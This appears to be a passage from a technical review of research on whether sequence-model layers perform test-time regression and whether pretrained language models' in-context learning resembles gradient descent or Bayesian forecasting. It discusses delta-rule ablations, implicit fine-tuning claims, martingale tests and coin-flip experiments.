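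A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, had a perplexity of 15.90 with the new layer and 16.81 with Kimi Delta Attention. A second comparison used models with 31.6 billion parameters, 3.2 billion of them active on any token, that include some softmax layers. Their average score on tests of knowledge, code, mathematics and common sense was 60.1 with Mamba-2, 61.3 with Kimi Delta Attention and 62.7 with the new layer.

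The test-time regression framework is broad enough to cover this layer too, which limits what the layer's success can prove. Song (2026) notes in *SWGDN* that the new update is still a preconditioned gradient step, but on a modified key-value pair.

Song's own experiment changed the data that enter the regression but not the update rule. Before each update, these recurrent layers blend a token's key and value with those of the three previous tokens, using weights that are fixed after training. Song instead used a small attention operation to choose the weights from the content. In a Gated DeltaNet-2 model with 340 million parameters, doing this for keys and values raised average accuracy at finding facts hidden in long texts from 35.0% to 44.9%. Doing it only for queries lowered accuracy.

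This pattern fits the regression account, in which keys and values are the training examples and queries are used only to read out the result. Song also found that neighbouring pairs became more alike, so successive updates may work like repeated gradient steps on one example. But a more flexible blend of neighbouring tokens could also improve retrieval in other ways.

### Damaging the inner regression

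The most direct challenge comes from Liu and colleagues, who studied layers that train a small network on keys and values while the model processes its input. They reversed the sign of the gradient, so that every update made the fit worse, and retrained the models from scratch. The language model's perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19, and an image classifier's accuracy rose from 79.3% to 79.6%. A model that renders new views of a scene performed very slightly worse.

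They also replaced each query with the token's own key. An accurate memory would then return mostly the current token's value and little about earlier tokens, but performance barely changed. Reducing the language model's layer to plain linear attention raised perplexity only to 16.80. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that such layers work by memorizing which value belongs to which key.

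Another of their tests is less informative. Taking more gradient steps per update in trained models improved the fit but worsened performance. The rest of the network had learned to work with the original number of steps, so any change might have hurt performance. Liu and colleagues give the same explanation.

Reversing the gradient is harmless because both types of layer tested minimize $-v^\top f(k)$ instead of squared error. If $f$ is linear and starts at zero, each step adds a multiple of $vk^\top$ to the memory and the reversed step subtracts it, so training can cancel the reversal by flipping the sign of the matrix that produces the values. This loss also has no minimum for a linear $f$, because enlarging the memory can lower it without limit. A lower loss therefore does not mean a more accurate prediction of $v$.

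The delta rule minimizes squared error, and changing the sign of the values would not compensate for reversing its update. For a key of length 1, the reversed update multiplies the error on the current pair by $1+\beta_t$ instead of $1-\beta_t$. With $\beta_t = 0.5$, ten repetitions of a pair would divide its error by about 1,000 under the normal rule and multiply it by about 58 under the reversed one, though a layer that forgets quickly might contain this growth. Liu and colleagues did not test a delta-rule layer, so a defender of the regression account can accept their results and limit the account to layers that minimize squared error.

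The delta rule can also be written as linear attention, with the prediction errors $v_t - M_{t-1}k_t$ in place of the values. But these errors depend on what is already in the memory, so the formula still contains the correction that distinguishes the delta rule from ordinary linear attention.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues retrained their 1.3-billion-parameter model without that correction, so it no longer subtracted the old prediction before writing to memory. They kept the number of parameters and the memory size the same. In the three retrieval tests in the table, the model must find facts hidden among distracting text.

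| Measure | With correction | Without correction |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 15.90 | 16.28 |
| Commonsense accuracy (%) | 53.1 | 52.6 |
| One fact in 4,000 tokens of prose (%) | 93.0 | 85.4 |
| One long random code in 2,000 tokens (%) | 89.8 | 72.1 |
| One of several facts in 4,000 tokens (%) | 37.8 | 30.9 |

Language modelling became only slightly worse, but retrieval became much worse. The regression account predicts this, because overlapping keys corrupt a memory that only adds, and the damage should be greatest when many associations share the same space. The retrieval scores are noisy (on the random-code test, Gated DeltaNet scored higher with 4,000 tokens than with 2,000), but removing the correction lowered all three.

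The experiment is better evidence for error correction than for least squares specifically. Any rule that erases the old answer before writing a new one might retrieve facts well, even if it isn't derived from a regression problem. To isolate the role of least squares, one could train versions of a delta-rule model that differ only in the accuracy of their solvers, measure each version's squared error over all its stored pairs, and check whether retrieval improves as that error falls.

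## Tests of whether pretrained language models follow a classical estimator

Small transformers trained only on regression problems can learn to run gradient descent on the examples in their prompts, but a language model trained on text may work differently. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, separate two claims. The first is that, for a given task, some weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that the weights produced by training on text do this for every well-defined task. The constructions by von Oswald and colleagues and by Akyürek and colleagues support only the first claim. Von Oswald accepted this limit in a comment on the Alignment Forum post *Paper: Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, and was still looking for a way to test pretrained models.

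### The claim that prompting is implicit fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the stronger claim about real language models. Their derivation drops the softmax from attention. The output for a query vector $q$ is then

$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i v_ik_i^\top\Big)q,$$

where $W_0$ comes from the text of the question and the sum runs over the tokens of the examples. Adding examples to the prompt therefore has the same effect as adding a matrix to $W_0$. A gradient step also adds a sum of such products, with error signals in place of the values $v_i$. Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients" and conclude that the examples fine-tune the model implicitly.

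The algebra is correct for linear attention, but it does not show that the values are gradients of a loss that measures performance on the task. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove a more general identity with the same limitation. Let $a$ be an attention layer's output without the examples and $a'$ its output with them. If the next layer multiplies this output by a matrix $W$, then

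$$Wa' = \Big(W + \frac{W(a'-a)a^\top}{\|a\|^2}\Big)a.$$

The examples thus act exactly like a change to $W$. This holds with softmax, for any prompt and any weights, even random ones. Dherin and colleagues point out that any sequence of updates $W_{i+1} = W_i + G_i$ is gradient descent on some sequence of linear losses. The claim that a model performs gradient descent is therefore testable only if one specifies the loss in advance.

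Dai and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning in GPT-style models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, using six text-classification datasets. They either put up to 32 examples in a model's prompt or fine-tuned it with one pass of SGD through the same examples, changing only the matrices that produce keys and values. With the smaller model, prompting corrected 86% of the errors that fine-tuning corrected. The two procedures also changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.19, compared with 0.002 for random changes.

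Agreement between the answers from prompting and fine-tuning is weak evidence that the two procedures are the same. On film reviews, the smaller model classified 70.5% correctly without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with prompting. Any method with 92.7% accuracy would correctly answer most of the cases that fine-tuning corrected, whatever its mechanism. The large difference in accuracy is better evidence that the procedures differ. Such differences are common enough that *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) describes an attempt to train models so that gradient updates imitate the effect of a prompt.

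### Untrained networks get similar scores

A cosine similarity of 0.19 corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees, which is closer than random directions in a high-dimensional space typically are, but far from a match. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether even this similarity depends on what the model has learned. It repeated the comparison with untrained transformers, which cannot learn in context. Across the five datasets reported, the attention-output similarity averaged 0.088 for untrained models and 0.086 for trained ones. Trained models scored higher on a measure of how the attention weights changed, averaging 0.22 against 0.15, though not on every dataset.

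They also found a flaw in the original measure, which scaled each output to length one before computing how it had changed. This scaling creates similarity between unrelated changes. For example, two random, perpendicular changes that are each $\sqrt3$ times as long as the original output get a similarity of 0.25. Without the scaling, the trained model's average similarity over all six datasets fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

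Examples in a prompt can affect a layer only through earlier layers, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning, a layer's gradient depends on later layers. Deutch and colleagues therefore tried a variant of gradient descent in which each layer makes its own prediction and learns only from that prediction's error. This raised the similarity from 0.102 to 0.167. A weaker correspondence with gradient descent may exist, but these scores are too low to establish it.

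### Order, sparsity and fine-tuning in LLaMA-7B

Shen and colleagues argue that in-context learning is not equivalent to gradient descent because it depends on the order of the examples. Full gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples, so their order has no effect. But reordering eight news-classification examples in a prompt changed LLaMA-7B's output probabilities, which rules out an exact equivalence with full gradient descent.

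Sensitivity to example order does not rule out SGD, which processes examples in sequence and which Dai and colleagues used for their comparison. Shen and colleagues found that prompting was more sensitive to order than SGD or the Adam optimizer, but the sensitivity of SGD depends on its step size. Suppose SGD fits one coefficient, starting at zero, to two examples with input 1 and outcomes 1 and 0. After one step of size $\eta$ on each, the coefficient is $\eta(1-\eta)$ if the outcome 1 came first and $\eta$ if it came last. The difference, $\eta^2$, is 0.01 for a step size of 0.1 and 0.25 for a step size of 0.5. The finding by Shen and colleagues is therefore evidence against SGD only at the step sizes they tested.

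A second objection is that LLaMA-7B's key and query matrices are much less sparse than those in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. The construction's matrices copy only the input, so at the size of LLaMA-7B's token vectors, more than 99.99% of their entries would have to be zero. But sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating every token vector and adjusting the matrices to compensate would fill in almost all the zeros without changing what the construction computes. The difference in sparsity therefore rules out the construction as written, but LLaMA-7B could still contain a rotated version.

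Shen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one to eight examples from each of four classification datasets and compared the results with prompting. They updated either the whole model or only the value matrix of a single layer. In every case, the ten most probable next words overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning the whole model on eight examples gave accuracies of 36% to 49%. Fine-tuning needed 512 examples to reach 65% to 75%, about the same accuracy as prompting achieved with far fewer.

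This is good evidence that prompting differs from fine-tuning to convergence, since each run made 200 passes through the examples. A defender of the gradient-descent account could reply that a forward pass would imitate at most a few steps of gradient descent. The overlap is also hard to interpret, because models fine-tuned with different learning rates or for different lengths of time usually overlapped little with each other. The constructions describe gradient descent on a small regression model inside the transformer, and that model need not correspond to any one value matrix. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search all possible sub-models and that a claim covering every task may be too strong to be a fair target.

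All the language models tested are old and small by current standards. The tests provide little evidence that these text-trained models fine-tune themselves in any ordinary sense, but they do not rule out gradient descent on some hidden, simpler model.

### A test of Bayesian forecasting that needs no prior

A language model could produce Bayesian forecasts without running gradient descent, but this is hard to test because nobody knows the model's prior. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses a test that works for any prior.

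It applies to exchangeable data, such as repeated flips of one coin, where the probability of a sequence does not depend on its order. Bruno de Finetti proved that forecasts for an unlimited exchangeable sequence always match those of a Bayesian who has some prior over an unknown parameter and treats the observations as independent given that parameter. Exchangeability also implies the martingale property, which means that if a forecaster simulates further observations from its own forecasts and conditions on them, its forecast must stay the same on average. The simulated observations contain no information about the world, so they should not move the forecast in any predictable direction.

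Suppose a Bayesian with a uniform prior on a coin's bias sees 3 heads in 4 flips. The forecast of heads on the next flip is $(3+1)/(4+2) = 2/3$, which is add-one smoothing. Now let the Bayesian simulate that flip. With probability 2/3 it is heads and the forecast for the following flip rises to 5/7. With probability 1/3 it is tails and the forecast falls to 4/7. The average is

$$\frac23\cdot\frac57 + \frac13\cdot\frac47 = \frac{14}{21} = \frac23.$$

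The same argument applies to every later flip. A model that also starts at 2/3 but moves to 0.75 after heads and 0.60 after tails would have an average forecast of 0.70 after the flip. Its forecast of heads would rise on average, and no prior could justify this for an exchangeable coin.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it. A model that forecasts the raw frequency of heads passes. After three heads in four flips, its forecast is 3/4. The next flip changes that to 4/5 with probability 3/4 or to 3/5 with probability 1/4, which averages 3/4. A model that always forecasts 50% also passes. Falck and colleagues therefore also test whether a model's uncertainty falls at the right rate as it sees more data.

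### Where the forecasts drift

Falck and colleagues gave models a set of observations, had them generate many continuations, and compared these with a Bayesian model's. The observations were coin flips with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and short text records of whether a patient had a symptom and a disease. The models included Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4.

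| Data | Observed | Simulated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | Most models within the Bayesian range; GPT-4 outside it for two of the three coins |
| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Gaussian numbers | 100 | 50 | Clear violations in every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Patient records | 80 | 40 | Violations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

GPT-3.5 also departed from the Bayesian model with other Gaussian settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coin flips than the largest GPT-3 model, and Falck and colleagues suggest this may be an effect of instruction tuning.

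One test measured uncertainty by estimating the coin's bias from each simulated continuation and recording the spread of the estimates. For a Bayesian, this spread roughly halves when the number of observed flips quadruples. The spread fell more slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident with few observations. Mistral and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate but did not match it exactly.

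These violations have practical consequences. Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug company that has results for half the patients in a trial and asks a language model to simulate the rest. A patient's predicted result could then depend on whether the model simulated that patient first or last. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) raises the same concern about simulated survey respondents.

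They are less decisive about what the model computes from the observed data. Falck and colleagues note that a small chance of error at each step accumulates over a long simulation. A model with a 1% chance per flip of drifting into some other kind of text would do so in 22% of simulations with 25 flips and 63% of those with 100. Falck and colleagues therefore limited the length of the simulations and removed outliers. Even so, a failure that appears only after many simulated flips may reflect unreliable generation more than a faulty response to the 50 observed flips.

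In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in another setting. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt. Its average forecast drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the prompt with five answers drawn independently from the model removed most of the drift. As Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge, a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. A model that always copied its first answer would also have a stable average, so this result does little to show whether the model learns from evidence as a Bayesian would.

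### Poor priors or poor updates?

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) compares language models' predictions of coin flips with Bayes' rule, and concludes that most errors come from bad priors and that the updates are close to Bayesian. All the models tested favoured heads before seeing any flips. Telling a model the coin's bias had little effect unless the model had instruction tuning; the others kept giving heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Showing the models actual flips worked much better, and as few as three made a clear difference.

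One experiment on how the models update their forecasts used 100 generated coin flips, with a 75% chance of heads for the first 50 and 25% for the rest. Exact Bayesian updating for a fixed coin did not fit the models' forecasts, but a version that discounts old evidence fitted much better. It keeps weighted counts of heads and tails and multiplies both by a factor $\gamma$ before adding each new flip. A factor of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating.

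The fitted discount factors $\gamma$ range from 0.31 to 0.91, although Gupta and colleagues describe the discount as slight. After many flips, the newest one has a share $1-\gamma$ of the total weight, so the effective memory is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ flips. That is 11 flips for the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, 8 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.4 for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. For Gemma, the latest flip alone has 69% of the weight, which is very far from the Bayesian rule of weighting all flips of a fixed coin equally.

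However, the discount is hard to interpret because the coin really did change, and a Bayesian who expected such changes would also give more weight to recent flips. The experiment therefore loosely supports Bayesian updating with a prior that allows the coin to change, but it does not show that models update correctly when the coin stays the same. In separate tests with a constant bias, 100 flips still did not fully correct the forecasts. A prior worth ten flips and centred on 70% heads would move the forecast for a coin with 20% heads only to about 25% after 100 flips, so a poor prior can explain an error that large only if it is also strong.

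*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on coins with a fixed probability of heads. It gave the models 100 flips in a conversation and asked for forecasts as the flips accumulated. The forecasts moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished the coins more clearly. But smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 50%, while larger models' often went too far towards 0% or 100%. Small models also gave noticeably different forecasts when all the flips arrived in one message.

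An ordinary prior can't easily explain overshooting. With the usual Beta prior for a coin, a Bayesian forecast always lies between the prior mean and the observed frequency. A forecast more extreme than both needs an unusual prior, such as one that allows only coins with a 5% or 95% chance of heads.

In a second task, models read 50 ratings from an unknown type of film viewer and predicted the viewer's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this did not reliably improve their rating predictions. A Bayesian forecast requires both steps, so a test of only the inferred type would have missed the failure. (Some gap was inevitable, because the prompt gave only average ratings for each type and the Bayesian reference used the full distributions.)

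Other evidence suggests that no single estimator describes all models. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, told a model how many of 10 flips were heads and asked it to predict the number in 100. They then simulated 10 new flips, using the predicted share as the probability of heads, and repeated the question with the new result. If each answer is a random draw from a Bayesian posterior, the answers eventually follow the model's prior, whatever the first flips were. If the model simply returns the observed frequency, the process eventually settles at all heads or all tails. Starting from 3 heads in 10, it ends at all heads 30% of the time.

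GPT-4o-mini matched the prediction for raw frequencies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B settled into the same distribution from every starting point, as Bayesian sampling predicts. When Cui and Yu asked how long a man of a given age would live, every model used prior knowledge rather than giving the maximum-likelihood answer, which is the man's current age. The same model's answers can therefore fit raw-frequency estimation on one question and Bayesian estimation on another.

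### Bayesian on average over orderings

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that models violate exchangeability but argue for measuring how much the violations worsen the forecasts. They measure this by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Bayesian forecast, the expected extra loss from using the model's forecast when the Bayesian one is correct.

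Averaging a model's forecasts over different orders of the same data never increases this loss on average. For example, suppose the Bayesian forecast is 2/3, and the model forecasts 0.75 after one ordering and about 0.583 after another. Each forecast has a loss between 0.02 and 0.03 bits, but their average equals the Bayesian forecast and has zero loss. In general, the expected loss from a single ordering equals the loss of the averaged forecast plus a term that measures how much the forecasts vary with order.

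When given 256 flips in a single order, Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.020 bits per forecast and Qwen2.5-14B lost 0.011 bits. All these forecasts include a 1% weight on a uniform forecast. A Bayesian who has seen $n$ flips loses about $0.72/n$ bits from not knowing the coin's true probability of heads, or 0.003 bits for 256 flips. If the model's errors are unrelated to this sampling error, the two losses add, and Qwen2.5-7B did about as well with 256 flips as a Bayesian would with 30. Averaging over orderings reduced its loss to 0.0022 bits, which raises the equivalent to about 140 flips. Most of its error therefore came from the order of the flips, and the remaining bias was small.

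The order sensitivity comes largely from the signals that encode each token's position. In small transformers that Chlon and colleagues trained from scratch, it vanished when they removed these signals. In Qwen2.5-7B, restarting the position numbers at each example reduced the variation between orderings about 21-fold but slightly increased the loss. On a task where the first example mattered, the same change greatly increased the loss. Language models need position information to process text, so some of their order sensitivity in coin-flip prompts may be a side effect of using it.

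The reduction in loss from averaging over orderings varies widely. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, averaging over 16 orderings of the examples lowered the loss by only 0.002 nats. When the prompt contained unordered pieces of evidence for a factual question, averaging lowered the loss by 0.104 nats for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.010 nats for Llama-3.1-8B.

"Bayesian on average" is still a weaker claim than it sounds, because people normally use a model with one ordering, not its average over orderings. Averaging also does not guarantee the martingale property. The model in the earlier example, whose forecast moved from 2/3 to 0.75 or 0.60, could depend only on the counts of heads and tails and still drift. Chlon and colleagues claim only that models' forecasts can be almost as good as those of an exact Bayesian.

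### Language models as numerical regressors

Chlon and colleagues also came close to testing ridge regression on a text-trained model. They gave Qwen2.5-7B lists of numbers in which each outcome was a noisy linear function of one or two inputs, and recorded its probabilities for the next digit. They compared these with Bayesian linear regression, whose mean prediction under a Gaussian prior is the ridge prediction.

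With one input, the correlation between the language model's average forecast and the Bayesian one rose from 0.94 after 25 examples to 0.99 after 100. With two inputs, it rose from 0.88 to 0.97. After 25 examples with two inputs, a deliberately wrong regression model matched the language model's average forecast slightly better than the correct one, with a correlation of 0.89, but the correct one matched better after 50. The full forecast distributions matched less well, differing after 100 examples by 0.13 bits with one input and 0.32 bits with two.

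The most informative comparison involves uncertainty. Least squares gives a single set of coefficients, and a forecast that treats them as exact has the same spread $\sigma^2$ for every query. The Bayesian forecast has variance

$$\sigma^2 + x_\star^\top\Sigma_n x_\star,$$

where $\Sigma_n$ is the posterior covariance of the coefficients. It therefore becomes wider for queries far from the data. After four examples with one input, Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts differed from the Bayesian ones by 0.77 bits and from the least-squares ones by 1.43 bits, and they were closer to the Bayesian forecast in 95% of cases.

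A model that made wide forecasts whenever it had few examples would also look more Bayesian on this measure, because the least-squares forecast is too confident. But that alone would not explain why the variance of the models' forecasts rose and fell with the Bayesian variance from query to query, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 across the models and tasks. This suggests that the models had learned something about where a regression is uncertain. The experiment does not show that they use ridge instead of least squares, because the two methods gave nearly the same average forecasts.

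Chlon and colleagues then found that a linear probe could recover the counts of zeros and ones almost perfectly from Qwen2.5-7B's internal vectors. When they copied the part of the vectors that contained the counts from one prompt into a second, the forecast for the second prompt moved most of the way to the forecast for the first. Copying random parts had almost no effect. The model therefore uses the counts. This does not identify which estimator it follows, because raw frequencies, add-one smoothing and Bayesian forecasts with other priors all use the counts too.

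### What would count as a refutation

No trained network will exactly satisfy an equality implied by Bayesian inference, and a test with enough simulated data will detect any difference. Rejecting exact Bayesian inference is therefore easy and often uninformative. But a Bayesian account that allows any prior and any discounting of old data could fit almost any set of forecasts. To make the account testable, researchers have to fix the prior using some prompts and then predict the forecasts for others.

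Suppose a model forecasts heads with probability 0.7 before any flips and 0.6 after one tail. The Beta prior that fits these forecasts is equivalent to 6 flips, 4.2 of them heads. After 10 heads and 20 tails, the forecast should be $(4.2+10)/(6+30) = 39\%$, regardless of the order of the flips. With the same prior and a discount factor of 0.88, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the forecast would be 7% if the tails came last and 74% if the heads did. These differences are large enough that we could tell the two accounts apart even if the model's forecasts were noisy.

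The comparison is also meaningful only if the rival account is strong enough. Chlon and colleagues found that, after four observations with four possible symbols, Qwen2.5-7B was closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the raw frequency by 0.76 bits. But the raw frequency gives zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared, and even the 1% uniform weight raises this only slightly, so almost any smoothing would beat it. When add-one smoothing was the rival, the Bayesian forecast's advantage was about 0.01 bits and sometimes reversed. Add-one smoothing is itself a Bayesian forecast, so this result doesn't count against the Bayesian account, but it means that we cannot tell from the data which prior the model uses.

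Judged this way, the evidence rejects exact Bayesian inference for a fixed coin in the models tested, but approximate Bayesian forecasts remain a useful description of some of them on simple data. It is uncertain how far this extends to the strongest current models, partly because BayesBench appeared in July 2026 but tested models from 2024. Gupta and colleagues also note that methods that read a model's probabilities directly are hard to apply to closed models, because the companies that run them may not provide those probabilities. Sampling many answers gives an estimate, but it costs more, and the company's software can distort the results.
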